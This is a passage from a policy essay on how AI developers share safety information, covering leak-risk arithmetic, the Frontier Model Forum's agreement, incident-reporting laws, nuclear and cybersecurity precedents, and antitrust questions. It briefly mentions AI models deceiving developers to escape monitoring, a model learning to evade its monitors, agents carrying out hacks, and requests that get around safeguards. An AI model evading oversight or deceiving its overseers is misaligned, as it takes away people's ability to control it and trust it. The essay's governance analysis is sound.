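| 50 | 63.6% | 0.73 |

With five members, a sixth must therefore bring a benefit of more than 1.81. A developer whose own model has the same weakness might gain 5 from hearing about it, because it could then fix the model. A university group with only a general interest in the weakness might gain 1, so the members should tell the developer but not the university group.

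Each new member adds less harm as the consortium grows, but only because the secret has probably leaked already. A consortium that judged each application separately might admit a fifty-first member for a small benefit, even if it should never have shared the finding with the first fifty. It needs to decide how many members to tell by comparing the total benefit of sharing the finding with the total risk of a leak.

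In von Hippel's model and in the OECD's statistics, more connections between organisations are generally better. When the information is hazardous, each new connection adds a risk of a leak, whether or not the partners compete. Under these assumptions, a consortium of fifty organisations would leak about two times in three, even if they all wished each other well.

### Why good intentions are not enough

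Some leaks are deliberate, but others come from hackers, a stolen laptop, an email sent to the wrong address or a court order. Suppose deliberate leaks make up half of each member's 2 per cent risk, and trust prevents all of them. Five members would still have a 4.9 per cent chance of a leak, and fifty would have a 39.5 per cent chance. The earlier condition for honest dealing does not reduce this remaining risk, because the threat of expulsion cannot deter unintended leaks.

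Even a single careful organisation can lose a dangerous secret. The US National Security Agency had secretly kept a method of breaking into Windows computers for its own use, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. A month later, criminals or spies used the method in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. A leak can therefore cause harm even after a fix is available.

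Well-meaning members can also release something on purpose because they misjudge the danger, as Szilard thought Joliot had. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five members each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a finding is safe to publish. If any member may publish it alone, the chance that somebody does is 41 per cent. If three members must agree, the chance falls below 1 per cent. A voting rule could therefore greatly reduce this risk even if no member's judgement improved. The same rule would let members block embarrassing findings, so it should cover only findings that an independent reader has accepted as hazardous.

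The model is too simple in several ways, some of which make it too pessimistic. Leaks are not fully independent. If all the members store their files with the same cloud company, one break-in may expose them all, and the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula implies. Attackers may also discover the finding themselves. If there is a 60 per cent chance that they would have done so anyway, the expected harm from the sixth member falls from 1.81 to 0.72. Secrecy can also do harm, because a developer that never hears about a weakness may leave it unfixed.

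Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. If each member has a 2 per cent chance of leaking each year, a consortium of five has a 40 per cent chance of at least one leak over five years. Members of a large group may also grow careless because nobody could trace a leak to its source.

The model also counts organisations rather than the people who might leak. A member's 2 per cent risk might come from ten employees with a risk of 0.2 per cent each. If every member told two people instead of ten, the chance of a leak from a consortium of fifty members would fall from about 63 to 18 per cent. This may be easier than excluding members, but it restricts the informal contact that carries tacit knowledge, because those two people cannot ask other colleagues whether a result looks odd.

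### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main arrangement for sharing such information among AI companies covers only six companies. The members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how the companies' experts and lawyers spent a year working out what members could share. Before the agreement, the Forum had mostly alerted members to findings that one of them was publishing, such as Anthropic's work on ways around a model's safeguards.

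The agreement covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, including requests that trick it into ignoring its rules and corrupted training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them, and information about who is behind these attempts.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or acting without human control.

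Information about vulnerabilities and threats is similar to that in ordinary cybersecurity. A company that learns about a weakness can fix it, which makes the information less dangerous. Capabilities of concern are harder to deal with. If a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, the developer can add safeguards, but the method that revealed the ability may still work on the next model and on models from companies outside the Forum, so a leak might cause harm for years.

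*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, May 2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve their safeguards, test models, detect attacks or do safety research. A partner could hardly check whether they comply. An engineer who trains a model to refuse another company's list of dangerous requests may also learn how to make it refuse fewer harmless ones, which customers would like. Von Hippel's Δ*R*, the extra profit a company earns from being the only one with the know-how, is probably small in such cases, so the companies may not mind this commercial benefit to a rival.

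In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information about security weaknesses, collections of requests that get around safeguards, and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum planned to pilot sharing with organisations outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI companies, and was still working on this in May. Its *Publications* page lists work up to the end of July 2026 but no report on the pilot.

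The leak model shows why a pilot with outsiders is difficult. Adding a seventh member as careful as the existing six would increase expected harm by 1.77. If the new member's chance of a leak were 10 per cent instead of 2, the increase would be 8.9. The companies with the weakest safeguards have the most to learn from the Forum, but they may also have the weakest security. The Forum could start by telling them about weaknesses its members have already fixed, and keep information about capabilities of concern within a smaller group.

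### What outsiders can check

Outsiders know who signed the agreement, what it covers and roughly how members may use the information. The Forum has not published the agreement itself or said how many warnings there were, how quickly they arrived, which companies sent them, or how many led to a change in a model. Its statement that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" may well be true, but no independent body has confirmed it.

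Some of the missing figures would be safe to publish. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a count of warnings in each category, but the count would show whether all six companies contribute warnings or four of them mostly receive them. The median time between a warning and a fix would be even more useful, although the Forum might want to delay publishing it if members were slow.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) shows operating revenue of $3 million in 2025, up from $2 million the year before, so the Forum cannot employ many people to analyse what members send. It also shows that the board consists of one person from each member company, most of whom work on policy or public affairs. They can negotiate an agreement, but they probably cannot order engineers to stop a product launch and fix a weakness.

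Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April on a use of the channel that the Forum's progress report did not mention. The three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which an outsider trains a model on the answers of another company's model, against that company's terms of service. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum director's testimony to a committee of Congress, called this a safety problem because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. The argument is fair, but the companies also lose money when somebody copies their models. Their readiness to cooperate against a common competitor is weak evidence that they would warn each other about their own failures.

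An outside evaluator could test the agreement without reading any messages. Suppose the UK AI Security Institute finds a new way around one member's safeguards and tells only that company. It could try the same method every week on the other members' models and on models from companies outside the Forum. If the members' models became resistant within two weeks and the outside companies' models took three months, members had probably shared the warning through the Forum. The institute would need to repeat this with several methods, because members may have better security teams. It would also have to set a date for warning everyone, since an experiment should not leave outsiders exposed for long.

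### Incidents that companies must report

The Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Companies share information continuously, in several directions and before anything has gone badly wrong. They report incidents to an authority afterwards, because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage. The Forum warns against confusing the three. Companies would tell their partners less if telling them about a near miss created a legal duty to report it.

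California and New York have made reporting compulsory, and the AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with such laws. The table shows the main terms in California and New York. The New York terms come from a law firm's account, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
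| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened |
| Deadline if people may soon die or suffer serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| First anonymised summary | 2027 | 2028 |
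| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The Forum objects to deadlines so short that a company has to report before it understands what happened. Its members would have to meet those deadlines, so they have an interest in longer ones. The objection is also weaker against these laws than it might seem. California asks for the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved a model in internal use, which a company can probably provide in three days. Both states let developers send corrections later.

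The definition of an incident is a bigger limitation. Both laws cover harm from a catastrophic risk, and the theft of a model or a loss of control over it if somebody is hurt. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A frightening event that injures nobody can easily fall outside this definition. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents that summer. In September the governor ordered state agencies to write new safety plans, which revived parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

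Neither law makes the state pass a report on to other developers. Suppose a company in California has an incident on 5 January 2027 and reports it on 20 January. A rival with the same fault might first read about it in the anonymised summary for 2028, which may leave out the details it needs. The Office of Emergency Services may send reports to the governor, the legislature, and state and federal agencies, but competitors are not on the list. Governments can use mandatory reports to learn how often things go wrong, but developers still depend on each other for quick warnings.

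The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so companies have one less reason to write vague ones, although the state could still use a report to seek a fine. Meserole asked Congress for similar clarity about information that companies voluntarily give the federal government, and for guidance on what they may tell each other under antitrust and export control law.

### Cybersecurity's sharing centres

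American companies have shared warnings about cyberattacks through formal centres for more than twenty-five years. In 1998 President Clinton encouraged each major industry to set up an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, and the banks opened theirs the next year. A bank that detects an attack can send the centre an anonymous description of it. Analysts remove identifying details, add what they know, and warn the other banks. A colour code on each message shows whether recipients may pass it on.

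Attackers often use the same tools against many targets, so a warning from one bank can protect another. Defenders also see different signs of attack, so they have much to tell each other. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the warnings that two leading security companies sold about 22 hacker groups they both tracked. On average, only 2.5 to 4 per cent of the technical signs of attack appeared in both companies' data.

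It is less certain whether they do so usefully. In *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman and colleagues studied a volunteer group of more than 4,000 members who shared suspicious web addresses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of the group's list came from existing sources, and at most 3.6 per cent of it related to the pandemic. However, established security services already knew only 25 per cent of the pandemic-related addresses when the group listed them, compared with 58 per cent of the whole list. The volunteers added most where they kept to the subject that had brought them together. This supports the Forum's decision to cover only a few categories, and Meserole's advice to Congress to value the usefulness of warnings over their number.

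Government-run sharing has had mixed results. A 2015 law gives companies some protection from lawsuits when they share technical signs of a cyberattack, and the Department of Homeland Security runs an automatic system for passing these signs on. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of signs shared through the system fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important contributor had stopped. An exchange that depends on one or two members can collapse quickly, which is a risk for the Forum because it has only six.

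Nobody appears to have shown convincingly that members of these centres suffer fewer successful attacks than similar organisations outside them. Members do pay for the service, however. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* advertises free enrolment, paid for by the state, in the centre that serves state and local governments. This is some evidence that the service is useful, though a state might also pay for it because it is cheap and sounds prudent.

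The centres can tolerate a fairly high risk of leaks because most of their information loses its value within days or weeks. Once the attackers change their methods, an old warning is almost harmless. In the leak model, *H* is small and falls quickly, so a centre can have thousands of members. The same is often true of reports of new ways around a chatbot's safeguards. But a centre with thousands of members would be a bad place to describe how a model gave useful help with a biological weapon.

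### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grew out of a failure to pass on a safety warning. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and reduced the flow of cooling water. They recovered before any serious damage. Engineers at the company that had designed the reactor wrote memos urging it to send its customers clearer instructions, but the company did not send them. Eighteen months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor designed by the same company. The operators made a similar mistake, and part of the core melted.

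American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. It collects reports of faults and near misses from every plant, works out which ones matter elsewhere, and sends the lessons to all operators. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant, watching people work. INPO gives the plant a confidential grade and discusses the grades at a private meeting of chief executives. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

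The companies accepted this partly because another accident at any plant could have ended the whole industry. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this idea. In terms of the extended steel model, *h* was very large. Most of the companies also sold electricity in separate regions at regulated prices, so Δ*R* was close to zero and they had less to lose by helping each other than AI developers do.

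Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and shut the plant down. INPO then sent the company a scathing report, and its two most senior executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the regulator. An operator that ignored its peers knew that the regulator could close its plant.

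The industry's record improved. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Over roughly the same period, plants' output rose from less than 60 per cent of their maximum to about 90 per cent. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, linked a 10 per cent rise in plants' output to later changes in ownership and regulation. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with.

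INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin layer of steel to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's teams nor the regulator's inspectors had caught it in time.

Operators were frank with INPO because it kept its reports from the public, although the regulator could see them. When a campaign group sued for access to the regulator's copies, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the government could keep voluntarily supplied information of this kind confidential. AI companies have no comparable ruling about their own safety reports, and Meserole asked Congress to clarify a similar point.

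Like INPO, the Frontier Model Forum has a confidential exchange, but it lacks most of INPO's other mechanisms. Nobody from one AI company inspects another, no insurer is known to adjust its prices in response to the Forum's findings, and chief executives do not have to explain a poor grade to their competitors. An AI version could start small, with staff from two or three developers spending a week watching how another company handles warnings about its models, without seeing the weights or training methods. They would mostly learn about human mistakes, which are embarrassing but seldom useful to an attacker, so they could safely share their findings with many companies.

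Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards organisation with wider ambitions by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. If Rees was right about INPO, a standards body with no such agency behind it will have trouble with any large member that decides to ignore it.

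## Competition law and who may join

A standards body run by competitors gives them a reason to meet often and compare plans, as many cartels have done. Suppose an engineer at one developer warns a competitor that a new model has learned to evade its monitors, and adds that this has delayed the launch until March. The competitor can then keep its prices up until March or postpone its own model, either of which hurts customers even though nobody proposed a deal.

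Competitors that share research on technology that benefits the public can also agree to hold that technology back. American car makers began sharing their research on pollution controls in 1955. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest of them of using the arrangement to delay the devices, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three knew how to. Their engineers had met for years to work on the technology. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the scheme. AI developers in a safety consortium could likewise agree to do only the minimum on safety.

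### What the law offers research partners

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them, because such agreements so rarely help customers. Courts assess most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Injured customers can sue for three times what they lost.

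In 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, whose supporters thought the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards organisations in 2004. Courts must now apply the rule of reason to a genuine research venture. Partners that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing face single instead of triple damages. If a notified venture illegally cost ten million subscribers $12 each, its members would owe $120 million rather than $360 million.

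*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a well-drafted safety partnership could qualify for the law's protection, because the law covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. It does not cover limits on output, or agreements that require members to do other research of their own. For example, a consortium that required a minimum of in-house safety research would probably lose protection for that rule. The rule might still be legal, but members would risk triple damages if a court found it illegal.

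Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) objects that notification suits formal contracts, while AI researchers often need to talk within days. For example, an engineer who calls a competitor about an odd test result has no contract to register. The objection is only partly convincing, because a standing consortium could register once and describe its purpose broadly enough to cover later conversations.

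Companies could also rely on guidelines from 2000 that described "safety zones" for collaborations the two agencies would not normally challenge, but the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, regrets the loss of the zone for research ventures in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). But that zone required at least three comparable research efforts outside the venture, so it probably would not have covered an alliance of all the leading developers.

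In 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked the agencies to address AI safety, and the Mercatus Center wanted them to presume that coordination on safety tests is legal. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that legal uncertainty does the most harm by preventing partnerships from forming, which is plausible, although nobody can count the partnerships it has prevented.

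European Union law also forbids agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than they must and leave real competition in place. Research agreements between competitors qualify automatically if the partners' combined market share is no more than 25 per cent. The leading developers would probably exceed that share and have to show that their agreement meets the conditions. British law works in much the same way. Because these companies also sell in Europe, an American exemption would not fully protect them.

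### Four things rivals might do together

No court appears to have ruled on safety cooperation between AI developers, so the table is an estimate based on how American courts have treated other industries.

| What the companies do | Likely treatment | Main danger | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a vulnerability | Rule of reason | Somebody mentions prices or launch dates | Low |
| Share a test, or test each other's models | Rule of reason, with single damages if registered | Tests of unreleased models reveal product plans | Low to moderate |
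| Agree on a safety standard | Rule of reason, if the process is fair | The standard shuts out a competitor or is deliberately weak | Moderate |
| Agree to delay a model | Possibly illegal *per se* | Customers wait longer and pay more | High |

Sharing information about vulnerabilities carries the least antitrust risk because it has a close precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to sharing information about cyberattacks, and in 2015 Congress exempted such sharing by law. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the 2015 law already covers part of what AI developers might tell each other.

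Testing is riskier when the models are unreleased. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been a reason. But the companies could just have wanted to keep their new models secret, so their choice is weak evidence that the law deterred them.

An agreed delay is much harder to defend. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the other developers, which stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. A company that pauses alone is safe from antitrust law because it has made no agreement. If companies sign a contract to pause together, a court may treat it as an ordinary limit on output. It is easier to defend a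 version in which each company makes a separate contract with the same auditor, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.

Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, also help prove an illegal agreement. Williamson's advice to replace vague promises with credible commitments is therefore legally dangerous here. Two companies that trusted each other enough to pause without a contract might be harder to prosecute, although courts can infer an agreement from behaviour and private messages.

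A consortium's aim of improving safety may not protect it under competition law. In the 1970s an association of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 as a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. A judge might treat a catastrophic risk from AI differently, because most of the people it threatens are not the companies' customers, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that argument.

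### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Members of both parties also introduced it in the House. The bill lists six kinds of risk, including theft of a model by China or another hostile state, help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over AI. It would let companies exchange information and assistance about these risks without breaking antitrust law.

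Under the same bill, companies could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of a model if they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they wanted to reduce and how. The sponsors did little to advertise this provision. The one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), lists only the sharing of threat information and assistance in its description of what companies can do. The press release, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage.

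Under the bill, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of what it did served any other purpose. It would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what it received. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

The safeguards are weaker for delays than for sharing. The clause that rules out price-fixing, boycotts and the division of markets applies only to exchanges of information and assistance. Companies would have to notify the government before a delay but would not have to wait for approval, and the government would have to keep the notice secret. A smaller developer might therefore never learn why three competitors had all postponed their models. Congress could fix this fairly easily by setting a time limit on each delay and requiring publication of a summary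 of the notice once the danger had passed.

The sponsors tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the defence bill included it by September, according to a Bloomberg report republished as *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026). Two days after that report, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. By mid-October the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, and lawmakers often drop provisions at that stage.

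### Amodei's essay and the lawsuit

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging developers to slow work on the most advanced systems so that researchers could better understand the dangers. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that Amodei asked the American government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation through a standards body or antitrust waivers. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, soon supported him. President Trump called the fears a hoax.

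Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He did not think they needed a waiver, and cited airlines as an industry in which competitors help each other with safety. But cooperation between airlines has also led to antitrust trouble. In 1992 the Justice Department accused eight of them of negotiating price rises through a shared computer system for publishing fares. One airline would post a higher fare that took effect weeks later, and withdraw it if the others did not follow. The airlines agreed to stop, without admitting they had broken the law.

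On the day of Lehane's disclosure, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. But he had voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines, so he may be more open to new guidance than to an exemption.

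On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had harmed paying customers by coordinating to slow AI development (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press report carried by Scripps News, 2026).

Companies' public support for a slowdown is weak evidence that they agreed to one. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to present facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behavior. The subscribers can point to the talks that OpenAI disclosed, but those were about safety, and OpenAI did not mention SpaceXAI. Google also released four models in seven weeks that autumn, which suggests it was not slowing down. But even a weak suit costs money, and if a judge lets the case continue, lawyers can demand internal messages. Company lawyers will now probably be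 more careful about what engineers write to their counterparts at other companies.

In October the Trump administration described the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 described the exemption the companies wanted as broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI had denied in September that it needed any waiver, so either the companies disagreed or they wanted research and delays to be treated differently.

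### Is an exemption necessary?

Just Security's article makes a good case for legislation. The June executive order set 30 days for the government's voluntary review of new models, and officials had reportedly considered 90. If three companies would all prefer to allow 90 days, but each fears losing customers by waiting alone, they can solve this only by agreeing to wait together, which antitrust law may forbid. Guidance from the agencies would not be enough, because it cannot stop a private lawsuit or a claim under state law. The agencies issued a statement on cyberattacks in 2014, but Congress still thought it necessary to pass a law the following year.

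The article also quotes Meserole's testimony that, because of antitrust concerns, the Frontier Model Forum's members had "not had a conversation" about how to counter the copying of their models. The Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote the article, is not a neutral source, since it had drafted a similar proposal and advised the bill's sponsors.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities should get special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes seven of them anonymously. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One said industries had long used safety as an excuse for standards that harmed competition. Another thought Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, while agencies could change their guidance more easily.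 A third wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, because developers had shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public.

The third answer is probably the best reply to Just Security. If a law required every developer to wait 90 days, none would lose customers by waiting, and developers would not need an agreement with each other. Felstead also considers this the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors, but he sees no sign that Congress will pass such a law soon. An exemption may therefore be a second-best way to get a delay that the government ought to require.

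A consortium that only does research needs one much less. Existing law already protects registered research ventures, and clear guidance would settle most of the remaining questions about warnings and tests. The agencies can also move quickly. In March 2020 they promised to answer companies' questions about joint work on the pandemic within seven days, although such reviews normally take months. They could make the same promise for AI safety without asking Congress.

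### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The standards organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning grew out of that proposal. He wanted industry to provide most of the body's funding, to pay for skilled staff and computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

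The companies first hoped for federal oversight. A draft executive order would have created a body run jointly by government and industry, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do anything more. This account comes from Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site that summarised The Information's reporting from unnamed sources.

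Under the plan, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have four main jobs:

- support tests by outside organisations before a model's release;
- decide how developers report accidents and security incidents;
- turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific requirements;
- certify auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had enough resources. Stan notes that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the Authority would have.

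The candidates to lead the certification body included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. Her knowledge would be valuable, but METR could hardly seek certification from a body that its chief executive advised. The group had not yet contacted some of the candidates.

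The launch could come as early as the end of 2026, but the Authority had no chief executive, published rules or settled membership when The Information reported the plan on 24 September.

### Who would write the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the largest developers, in an essay of 13 September, of using fear to write rules for everybody else. He called the result "a cartel by another name". *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compared Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing the approval process for the generic drugs that compete with theirs.

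Companies have used safety standards for this purpose before. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of the American electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the fire safety association that wrote the code, paid for them to attend its annual meeting, and told them how to vote. The proposal to allow plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies. The steel makers had a respectable argument, because there were real questions about how plastic behaves in a fire.

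Even a standard written in good faith can be harder on small companies. If an audit costs $5 million, a developer with sales of $20 billion pays 0.025 per cent of its sales, while a start-up with sales of $25 million pays 20 per cent. A seemingly neutral rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be impossible for developers of open models, which anyone can download, because they cannot recall the copies already on thousands of computers.

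One reply is that the standards can apply only to the most capable models. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Wallstreetcn reports that Meta and most developers of open models would fall outside the Authority's first round of assessments. They would avoid the assessments for now, but they might also have no vote on the rules that would apply once their models improved.

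Another reply is that a slowdown limited to the best models would hurt the leaders, because everybody else could catch up. This is a good argument against the cartel charge, since a cartel that restricts its own output makes money only if outsiders cannot supply the customers it turns away. But the leaders would benefit from slowing down if their safety standards also held back the followers, which is the combination that worried Ferguson. The people who approve a joint delay should therefore not also decide which smaller companies may sell their models.

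It may also be right to exclude some models. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it to ignore its safeguards, so a rule against openly releasing a model that gives expert help with biological weapons could be both sensible and profitable for the companies that proposed it. The steel makers' case is a reason to look at who decides on such rules as well as the reasons they give. Smaller developers, customers and independent scientists could hold most of the votes, and the Authority could publish the evidence for each rule unless that evidence was hazardous.

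American law already gives a consortium some reason to share control widely. The 2004 extension of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects standards organisations from triple damages only if they are open, balance different interests, and offer a fair procedure and a right of appeal. A body in which three companies made all the decisions would not qualify. The protection covers only the organisation itself, so its member companies could still face triple damages.

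### Rules in place of trust

The Authority would rely less on trust and more on making cheating visible and punishable. The earlier condition for honest behaviour shows what this could achieve. If a company that is caught cheating also has to pay a fine *F*, honesty pays when

*g* ≤ *q* · (*δb* / (1 − *δ*) + *F*)

With the yearly benefit of cooperation (*b*) set to 1 and the discount factor (*δ*) to 0.5, as in a fast race, the largest gain from cheating (*g*) at which honesty still pays is:

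| Chance of detection (*q*) | No fine | Fine worth five years of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

Audits and fines work far better together than alone, because a fine rarely deters a company that expects to escape detection. But a voluntary body cannot rely on large fines alone, because a member that can leave freely will do so when the fine exceeds the value of staying. American stockbrokers accept FINRA's penalties largely because most of them must belong to it to deal with the public. The Authority would need something similar, such as customers or insurers that insisted on membership, or a deposit that each company would forfeit if it cheated.

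The Authority's punishments could also violate antitrust law. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas dealer, Harold Silver, and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that the exchange had violated the Sherman Act because it had given him no chance to defend himself. The Authority could face the same claim if it withdrew a developer's certificate without a hearing and the member companies' business partners then dropped that developer.

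Innovation systems theory allows for such rules. Lundvall expected associations and codes of conduct to keep partners honest, and the usual definition of an innovation system includes the rules its members follow. But innovation economists valued rules mainly for helping people learn from each other, and an auditor who can punish a company may learn less from its staff. Bruneel and colleagues found extra transaction problems in their survey, which is at least a hint that formal ties have drawbacks.

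Fines can also change how people think about an obligation. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals at those six roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for the extra time. The study involved parents and a small fine, but an AI developer could similarly come to treat a modest penalty for late incident reports as a cost of doing business.

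The Authority would therefore do better to keep its inspectors apart from the engineers who exchange advice. It could punish a company for hiding a serious incident or publishing a false test result. Engineers who wanted to ask a competitor why their own monitor had failed would use a separate channel, such as the Frontier Model Forum. Its staff would not pass their questions to the inspectors unless there was an immediate danger.
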